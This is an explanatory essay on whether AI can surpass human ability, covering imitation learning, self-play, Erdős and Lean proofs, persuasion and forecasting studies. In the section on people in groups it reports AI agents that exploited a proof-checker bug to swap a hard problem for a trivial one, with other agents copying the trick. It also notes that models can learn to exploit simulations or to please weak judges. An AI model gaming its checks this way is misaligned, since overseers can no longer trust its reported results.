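Abreu and colleagues tested averaging and selection with a large network of invented facts. They trained a language model on short texts written by simulated experts, each of whom had some correct and some false beliefs. When the experts made independent mistakes, 100 of them were enough for the model to be over 80 per cent accurate, although each expert knew only 20 per cent of the facts. The right answer could still be the most common one because the wrong answers were spread over many alternatives.

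In the test of selection, each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, concentrated in particular topics. The chance that an expert would write down a fact was

α × (the expert's accuracy on the topic) + (1 − α)

At α = 1, experts never write about topics on which they are always wrong. At α = 0.8, the lowest value in the test, they write about such topics a fifth as often as about topics they know perfectly. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, and its accuracy rose with α. Real experts usually write more about their own fields, but on a subject like dieting, confident amateurs may write more than experts.

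### Combining what different people know

Sometimes different people each know part of an answer that nobody has put together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation in the fingers, while others reported that fish oil thins blood. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later supported the idea.

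Abreu and colleagues call this "skill generalization" and tested it with questions that join two facts. One text might say where a singer was born, and another might name that town's mayor. The model then has to name the mayor of the singer's birthplace, although no expert knew both facts. This works only if the training data contains enough examples of joined facts that learning to combine them is simpler than memorising every answer.

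Combining facts across fields was much harder than averaging or selection. After training on 80,000 examples that joined facts from a single expert's field, the model correctly answered 34 per cent of the questions that crossed fields, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule. It could recall nearly all the separate facts, so most of its failures came from not combining them. More varied wording in the texts raised the score to 37 per cent, and letting the model write out the middle step raised it to over 60 per cent. The model had a billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have, though Abreu and colleagues found that larger models did little better in early tests.

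### Shared errors and missing knowledge

None of these methods can correct an error that everyone shares. If three people are each right 70 per cent of the time but always make the same mistakes, their majority is still right only 70 per cent of the time. There is also no better expert to select, and combining false beliefs is unlikely to produce a true one.

Imitation also cannot supply observations that nobody has made. A model trained only on texts from before the invention of the telescope could not have listed Jupiter's moons. Zhang and colleagues say their chess result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts, and Abreu and colleagues leave the discovery of new skills out of their framework.

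The boundary is less clear in mathematics, because every proof starts from axioms that people already know. A long enough chain of familiar steps can lead to a theorem that nobody has proved. The hard part is finding that chain among an enormous number of useless ones.

### Learning from outcomes

A program can also learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, it receives a score for what it does and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The score can come from the rules of a game or a test of the result, so it doesn't have to depend on how well people do the task.

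DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess this way, without any human games. It was given only the rules and played against itself, starting with random moves. In each position it searched ahead, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who would win. DeepMind then trained the network to suggest the moves that the search had ranked highest and to predict how the games had ended. A better network improved the search, which then gave the network better moves to learn from. Because AlphaZero played itself, its opponent was always about as strong as it was. As Zhang and colleagues note, it far surpassed earlier champion programs such as Stockfish. How much a program can gain from self-play also depends on how much room for improvement the game leaves.

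Language models start from human text rather than random moves, which makes reinforcement learning much more practical. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries, and training can then reinforce that success. If it succeeds once in a billion attempts, the chance falls to one in a million, so there is almost never a success to reinforce. Imitating people can raise a model's success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work.

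*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) gives two reasons why human performance is not an upper bound for these models. They train on far more text than anyone could read, and they also receive reinforcement learning. At the time, much of the reward came from people's ratings of the models' answers. Developers now also use problems where a computer can check the answer, such as sums with a known result or programs that must pass a set of tests.

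A computer can also check a mathematical proof written in Lean, a programming language for exact reasoning. On a forum for Lean users, Asher (2025) compared training on Lean-checkable problems to AlphaZero's method. A model can practise on a problem even if no person has solved it, because the checker needs only the problem and the proposed proof.

### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems are a good test of the imitation argument because they have no published solution to copy. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems that Thomas Bloom chose from the 652 still open in August 2026. He looked for problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

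Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results, from September. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write the proof in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, it solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000.

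These results refute the claim that a model can only reproduce what people have already done, though success was rare under those conditions. Having to write in Lean probably lowered the score, because Lean's library lacks many results that mathematicians take for granted. When another OpenAI model solved an Erdős problem about distances between points, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

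According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), more solutions soon followed, and people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many came from a single release by OpenAI. Its results can't be compared directly with Astra's 2 out of 68 because OpenAI did not have to keep to Epoch's budget.

In that release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by a model not yet available to the public. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised 14 others.

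Most of the results still depend on human checking. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Outsiders cannot calculate the model's success rate without them.

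Lean checks each step of a formal proof, but it doesn't check that the proof matches the paper that comes with it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the paper did not match. Hansen still thinks the Lean proof solves the problem.

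The source of the proof's ideas is also disputed. Infobae reports that two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which the company denies. If they are right, the proof is weaker evidence that a machine can go beyond what people know.

A result from late October tests the imitation argument more directly, because it contradicts a long-held expert assumption. The problem is to make n yes-or-no choices that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the exponential time hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. A model that only repeated expert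 opinion would probably have called the hypothesis true.

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that outside researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon wrote simpler versions of the proof. The post's author had not checked the original but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis is false. Such follow-up work is better evidence than a Lean certificate alone because it shows that people can understand and reuse the argument.

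Some later claims have had less human scrutiny. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of a 1979 conjecture about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently. Anthropic's proof passed three independent checking programs, but there was no public record of a full review by human experts.

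In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger thezvi makes the still larger claim that Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that Lean users have verified the proof. One newsletter is weak evidence for such an important result. Alpöge also says he guided the early work before Claude outpaced him, so the proof would not show what Claude could do alone.

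### When answers are hard to check

Lean almost never accepts a false proof, whereas a human judge can mistake a persuasive answer for a correct one. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. If a model is right 10 per cent of the time, the share of accepted answers that are right is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.53

Nearly half of the rewarded answers are therefore wrong. On harder questions, where the model is right only 1 per cent of the time, 91 per cent of the rewarded answers are wrong. Training on these rewards could make the model more persuasive without making it more accurate. An unreliable judge causes the most error on the hardest questions, where a machine would have to improve most to surpass people.

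Even mathematics has this problem when nobody has translated the proofs into Lean. In February 2026 OpenAI tried its model on ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After experts had commented, the company thought at least five attempts were probably correct, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that an attempt it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

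In other fields the outcome is clear but slow or expensive to obtain. A trial of a new drug can take years, and a government can't try a thousand versions of a tax reform to see which works best. A simulation is faster, but a model trained in one may learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes.

Even when people have to supply the reward, the machine isn't limited to their level of performance. Many people can recognise a good joke that they could not have written, and Bowman notes that people have taught models to do some simple tasks more accurately than their teachers can. The limit then depends on how well people can judge the results, and they may be much better at judging than at doing the task, or only slightly better.

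Skills learned on checkable problems might also help with other kinds of work. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes how an OpenAI team prepared a model for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The team chose reinforcement learning methods that could improve reasoning in several fields.

It is hard to tell how well this works, because researchers have the same difficulty measuring progress in these fields as training for it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that its collection of open problems includes only those whose solutions a computer can verify. The most impressive results therefore come from work where learning from outcomes should help most.

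## Whether there is a ceiling at or near the human level

A machine that learns from people can still outperform them. There might be a ceiling near the human level for other reasons, if people can already understand everything there is to understand or if extra intelligence soon stops being useful. Some limits apply to every possible mind, but they create such a ceiling only if people are already close to them.

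### Limits on every mind

Genewein and colleagues list physical limits that would bind even a superintelligence. For example, no signal travels faster than light, and erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated in 1961:

minimum energy = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a brain that runs on 15 watts could erase at most 5 × 10^21 bits a second. If its 10^14 connections each carry about five signals a second, it handles about 5 × 10^14 signals a second, one ten-millionth of that limit. Each signal may involve erasing many bits, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that physics would stop machines near our level.

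Logic also sets limits, as Alan Turing showed in 1936 when he proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish running. The same limit applies to people working with pencil and paper, and it leaves an enormous range of problems that a better thinker could solve. As Genewein and colleagues note, good approximations are often enough, which is why chess programs beat every human player without searching every possible game.

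### "Only" speed and memory

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation. On his account, a machine could think faster or remember more, but it could not grasp an idea that people could never understand. He builds on the fact that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. A person following instructions with pencil and paper can do the same.

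The time and memory can be enormous, though. A language model with a billion parameters does about two billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need 63 years to produce that token.

Carrying out the steps is also different from understanding them, so Deutsch must also claim that people can put every true explanation into a form they can grasp. They often can. For example, a proof that is enormous in Lean can take only a few pages in ordinary mathematics. But logicians have shown that some short statements have only extremely long proofs, so a readable version may not always exist.

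The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book of that name. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would complete four years of work on a doctoral thesis in three and a half hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter.

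If Deutsch is right, he has ruled out the quality form of superintelligence but not the other two. A machine with those two could still beat people at any task with a deadline, and Bostrom adds that a superintelligence of any one form could eventually build the others. So the word "only" is justified for what people could understand in principle, but not for what they could achieve in a lifetime.

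Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suspects that the limit is in the machines. His hypothesis, the abstraction barrier, is that a model trained on human concepts can recombine them but can't form new ones from raw observation, so its advantage over people might come solely from speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues ask what a model would achieve if its training text covered only pre-Newtonian science. It probably wouldn't arrive at general relativity, but nobody who had read only those texts would either, since getting there took generations of people and many experiments. The example shows the importance of time and observation more than a difference between machine and human minds.

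### Chollet's argument from environment and culture

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC benchmarks, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and an upbringing as well as a brain. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and noted that children who grow up without human culture don't develop normal human abilities. On this view, improving only an AI's "brain" would achieve little, like speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. He also argued that if brains were the bottleneck, people with exceptional IQs would have extraordinary power, which they don't.

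Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agrees that every learner needs some experience of its environment, but denies that it must need a lot. His example is a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails,

chance of heads on the next toss = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

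After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule puts the chance of heads at 151/227, or 67 per cent. If a coin lands on heads 73 per cent of the time, the estimate gets close to that within a couple of hundred tosses. The rule works just as well for a coin that lands on heads 7 per cent of the time, although it starts with no information about either coin. A general method can therefore work in many environments, but how much experience it needs has to be measured in each one.

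Yudkowsky's main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and became far better than any person. It learned only by playing itself, without the centuries of recorded games and the other players that human masters learn from. In those three days it played about 4.9 million games, which would take someone playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. It could gain this much experience so quickly because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. Nobody can simulate a living cell or an economy nearly as well, so Chollet's point is still a serious objection in such fields.

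Yudkowsky has a better reply to the argument that infers a ceiling from the differences between exceptional people and everyone else. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster, so his career shows little about what such a brain could do. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that doesn't limit what people can do. The reply refutes the inference, though it doesn't show how far above us a machine could get.

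### People in groups

Chollet also argued that civilisation solves problems that no individual could. A February 2026 article in The Conversation made a similar case and concluded that comparing AI with individuals is misleading. Scientists depend on shared language, methods and institutions, and a group with diverse views can outperform its best member.

This is a good reason to compare machines with groups, but the article also claims that AI systems work alone and don't cooperate. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, while some tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott.

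Groups of people can also be inefficient. MIRI's reply cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with help from four strong players. However, designing an aircraft is much easier to divide among many people than choosing a chess move, so a machine that outperforms every individual engineer might still be far behind an aircraft manufacturer.

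But machines can also form groups, so a ceiling on each machine would not necessarily limit what machines can do together. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware becomes about 1.5 times as cost-effective, investment in it grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these figures give about 11-fold annual growth in effective computing power. If individual AI systems stopped improving at the level of a competent person but the number of copies grew tenfold a year, a company with 1,000 copies would have 100 million after five years. It is an open question whether near-identical copies can gain as much from cooperation as people with different skills do.

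### Headroom

How far a machine can surpass people also depends on the task. A task's headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has none, because a child can learn never to lose, and a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child.

Chess turned out to have a lot of headroom. The highest rating any person has reached is 2,882, by Magnus Carlsen. The best programs have ratings about 700 points higher, though they earn them mostly against other programs. In the Elo system, the weaker player's expected score is

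1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^1.75) = 0.017

A draw is worth half a point, so a score of about 2 per cent means three or four draws in 100 games and no wins. People couldn't have discovered the size of this gap by studying the best human players, because it became visible only when programs surpassed them.

### Diminishing returns

More computing power can produce smaller and smaller improvements. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average, so a program that examines every possibility d moves ahead has to consider 35^d positions. With ten times the computing power, it can look further ahead by

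log 10 / log 35 = 0.65 moves

A thousand times the computing power lets a program search slightly less than two moves further ahead, one by each player. Better methods help more. A program can skip lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow, which at best reduces the number of positions in a search d moves deep to about 35^(d/2). Ten times the computing power then adds 1.3 moves.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a survey which found that performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

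How disappointing these diminishing returns are depends partly on how we measure playing strength. Each additional 400 Elo points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten, so steady growth in ratings is exponential growth in that ratio. Diminishing returns slowed chess programs down, but by either measure they kept improving after they had passed the best human players.

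Research can have diminishing returns too. Thorstad notes that in the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Sustaining the growth in transistors per chip took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Genewein and colleagues reply that if effective computing power grows tenfold a year, the number of artificial researchers could grow 18-fold in little more than a year. The reply applies only to the thinking part of research, since experiments would still take time.

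Thorstad argues against the prediction that machines will rapidly improve themselves until they are many times more intelligent than people. He is willing to assume that they can approach human intelligence, and accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder them from going slightly beyond current knowledge. His argument is a good reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't imply a ceiling near the human level.

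### What nobody can predict

In some fields the world itself limits what intelligence can achieve. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny errors in measurement grow until they ruin the forecast. If the errors double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times as precisely delays the failure by log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings, which is less than a week. Cleverer reasoning can't replace the missing measurements. The investor Clifford Sosin, quoted in the newsletter Noahpinion, makes the general point that a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new facts.

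Forecasts of single events have a similar limit. Suppose the available information gives an event a probability p, and a forecaster says q. Their expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is irreducible error, so skill can reduce only the second. If p is 70 per cent, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and someone who says 80 per cent expects 0.22, which is only 0.01 worse. But p depends on the information available. A forecaster who finds a document that others missed may learn that the probability is 90 per cent, for which the best expected score is 0.09.

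In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people are already near the limit of irreducible error in many fields. They accept that machines far surpass people at chess, where speed matters, but think speed is irrelevant to most other work. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of the essay, says both predictions will probably fail, and results from 2026 allow a partial check.

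### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with increasingly skilled people. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how many more points participants' views moved with each kind of persuader than in the control group.

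| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. For the last row, they could also practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After this coaching, they made more factual claims but were not significantly more persuasive than before.

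The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 50 words at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95 per cent interval −1.7 to 1.6).

These results refute the idea that people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in text conversations. They also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed rarely matters, since speed and length together account for AI's lead over the coached debaters. But they don't show that AI finds better arguments than the best debaters when both write equally little. A machine would face some of the same limits in a doorstep conversation, because people can listen only so fast.

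The results also don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice. In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. That is closer to a test, but many people are glad to give to charity, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected an earlier donation experiment for this reason. A direct test would be hard to run ethically, since researchers would have to persuade people to harm their own interests.

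### Forecasting

AI has improved at forecasting faster than expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its community of forecasters by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. An AI won the Metaculus Cup in September, and other AI systems came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reports.

The system in second place came from Mantic, a British company. According to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026), Mantic gave Abelardo De La Espriella a 40 per cent chance of becoming president of Colombia, when the consensus was about 30 per cent. He won, so Mantic's Brier score was 0.36, compared with 0.49 for the consensus. Mantic's chief executive chose the example, and one question proves little, but the election is the kind of event Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

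The Cup result refutes the claim that AI can't win an open contest against experienced forecasters, but not the narrower prediction about trained teams and geopolitics. The Cup also covered economics and culture, and the human entrants shared a prize of only $5,000, so some may not have tried hard. In another contest that summer, a team of ten professionals finished level with a team of the ten best bots. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes recent tournaments as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests.

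Betting profits are also weak evidence. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That is slightly less than 16 doublings. If every bet were a double-or-nothing coin toss, about 1 bettor in 65,000 would win 16 times in a row by luck, and the winners are the ones newspapers report on. FutureSearch's portfolio, which started with $100,000, has gained a less dramatic 6 per cent since June.

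Telling the Future says that AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's, but that AI can do a week's research in half an hour. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. The system gains by finding information that changes p in the formula for Brier scores. Human judgement could therefore be close to the best possible with the information people have time to read, but still well below what a faster reader can achieve.

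If AI and the best human forecasters are now about equal, both may have reached the limit of what anyone can predict. Or AI may still be improving and happened to catch up in 2026. Results from the next few years should show which is right, because AI's scores would stop improving after matching ours only if both had reached the limit.

### Why the economy has changed slowly

In 2026, commentators disagreed about why such capable machines had not changed the economy more. Noahpinion observed in July that AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old mathematical problem, yet employment was stable and productivity growth was respectable but not amazing. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blamed governance and other bottlenecks.

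Chollet offered a more radical explanation in March 2026. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a mind turns information into ability, and he thinks this efficiency has an upper bound. He compared improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because a nearly perfect sphere can't get much rounder. If people needed 100 examples to learn something and the best possible learner needed 80, no machine could cut the number by more than a fifth. Chollet accepts that individuals are not quite at the bound and that machines have more speed and memory, but he thinks people can mostly make up for this with tools.

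Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* similarly suggested the same month that people may be near the theoretical maximum at judgement and at finding patterns in sparse data. AI may therefore never be much better than a thoughtful person at recommending a film or a place for lunch. This is possible, but choosing lunch may just be a task with little room for improvement, like noughts and crosses. Nobody has measured how close people are to the maximum in general, and AIXI, the theoretical ideal, can't be computed.

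The slow economy is weak evidence for a bound on intelligence, because bottlenecks such as slow permits would produce the same result. A bound would also hold back AI in fields with few practical obstacles, such as mathematics, but progress there has been fast. Even *AI is not normal technology*, which forecasts that AI will transform human life, expresses doubt that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

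AI that reached a ceiling could still have large effects if it became cheap. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years, even if the best systems never improved.

### What could stop progress

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible obstacles on the way from human-level AI to superintelligence, each with ways around it:

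| Obstacle | Why it might slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of data | models run out of good new text | simulations, self-play and data that AI produces |
| Cost and resources | money, chips and energy can't keep up | revenue from AI and greater efficiency |
| Limits of neural networks | current methods can't produce general intelligence | extending or replacing the methods |
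| Harder research | each advance takes more effort | AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | models can't form new concepts | learning by interaction, or large groups of AI systems |
| Evaluation | nobody can measure general ability above the human level quickly enough | automated tests and AI assistance for human judges |
| Deliberate slowdown | accidents or public opposition lead to restrictions | competition between companies and countries |

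Shortages of money or energy could halt progress at any level, and it would be a coincidence if they did so near the human level. Lack of data, the abstraction barrier and the problem of evaluation are more closely tied to that level, because they arise where machines run out of human text, human concepts and human judges. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much each obstacle matters.

Governments could also stop progress near the human level if they decided that more capable machines were too dangerous. That ceiling would last only as long as every country able to build such machines respected it.
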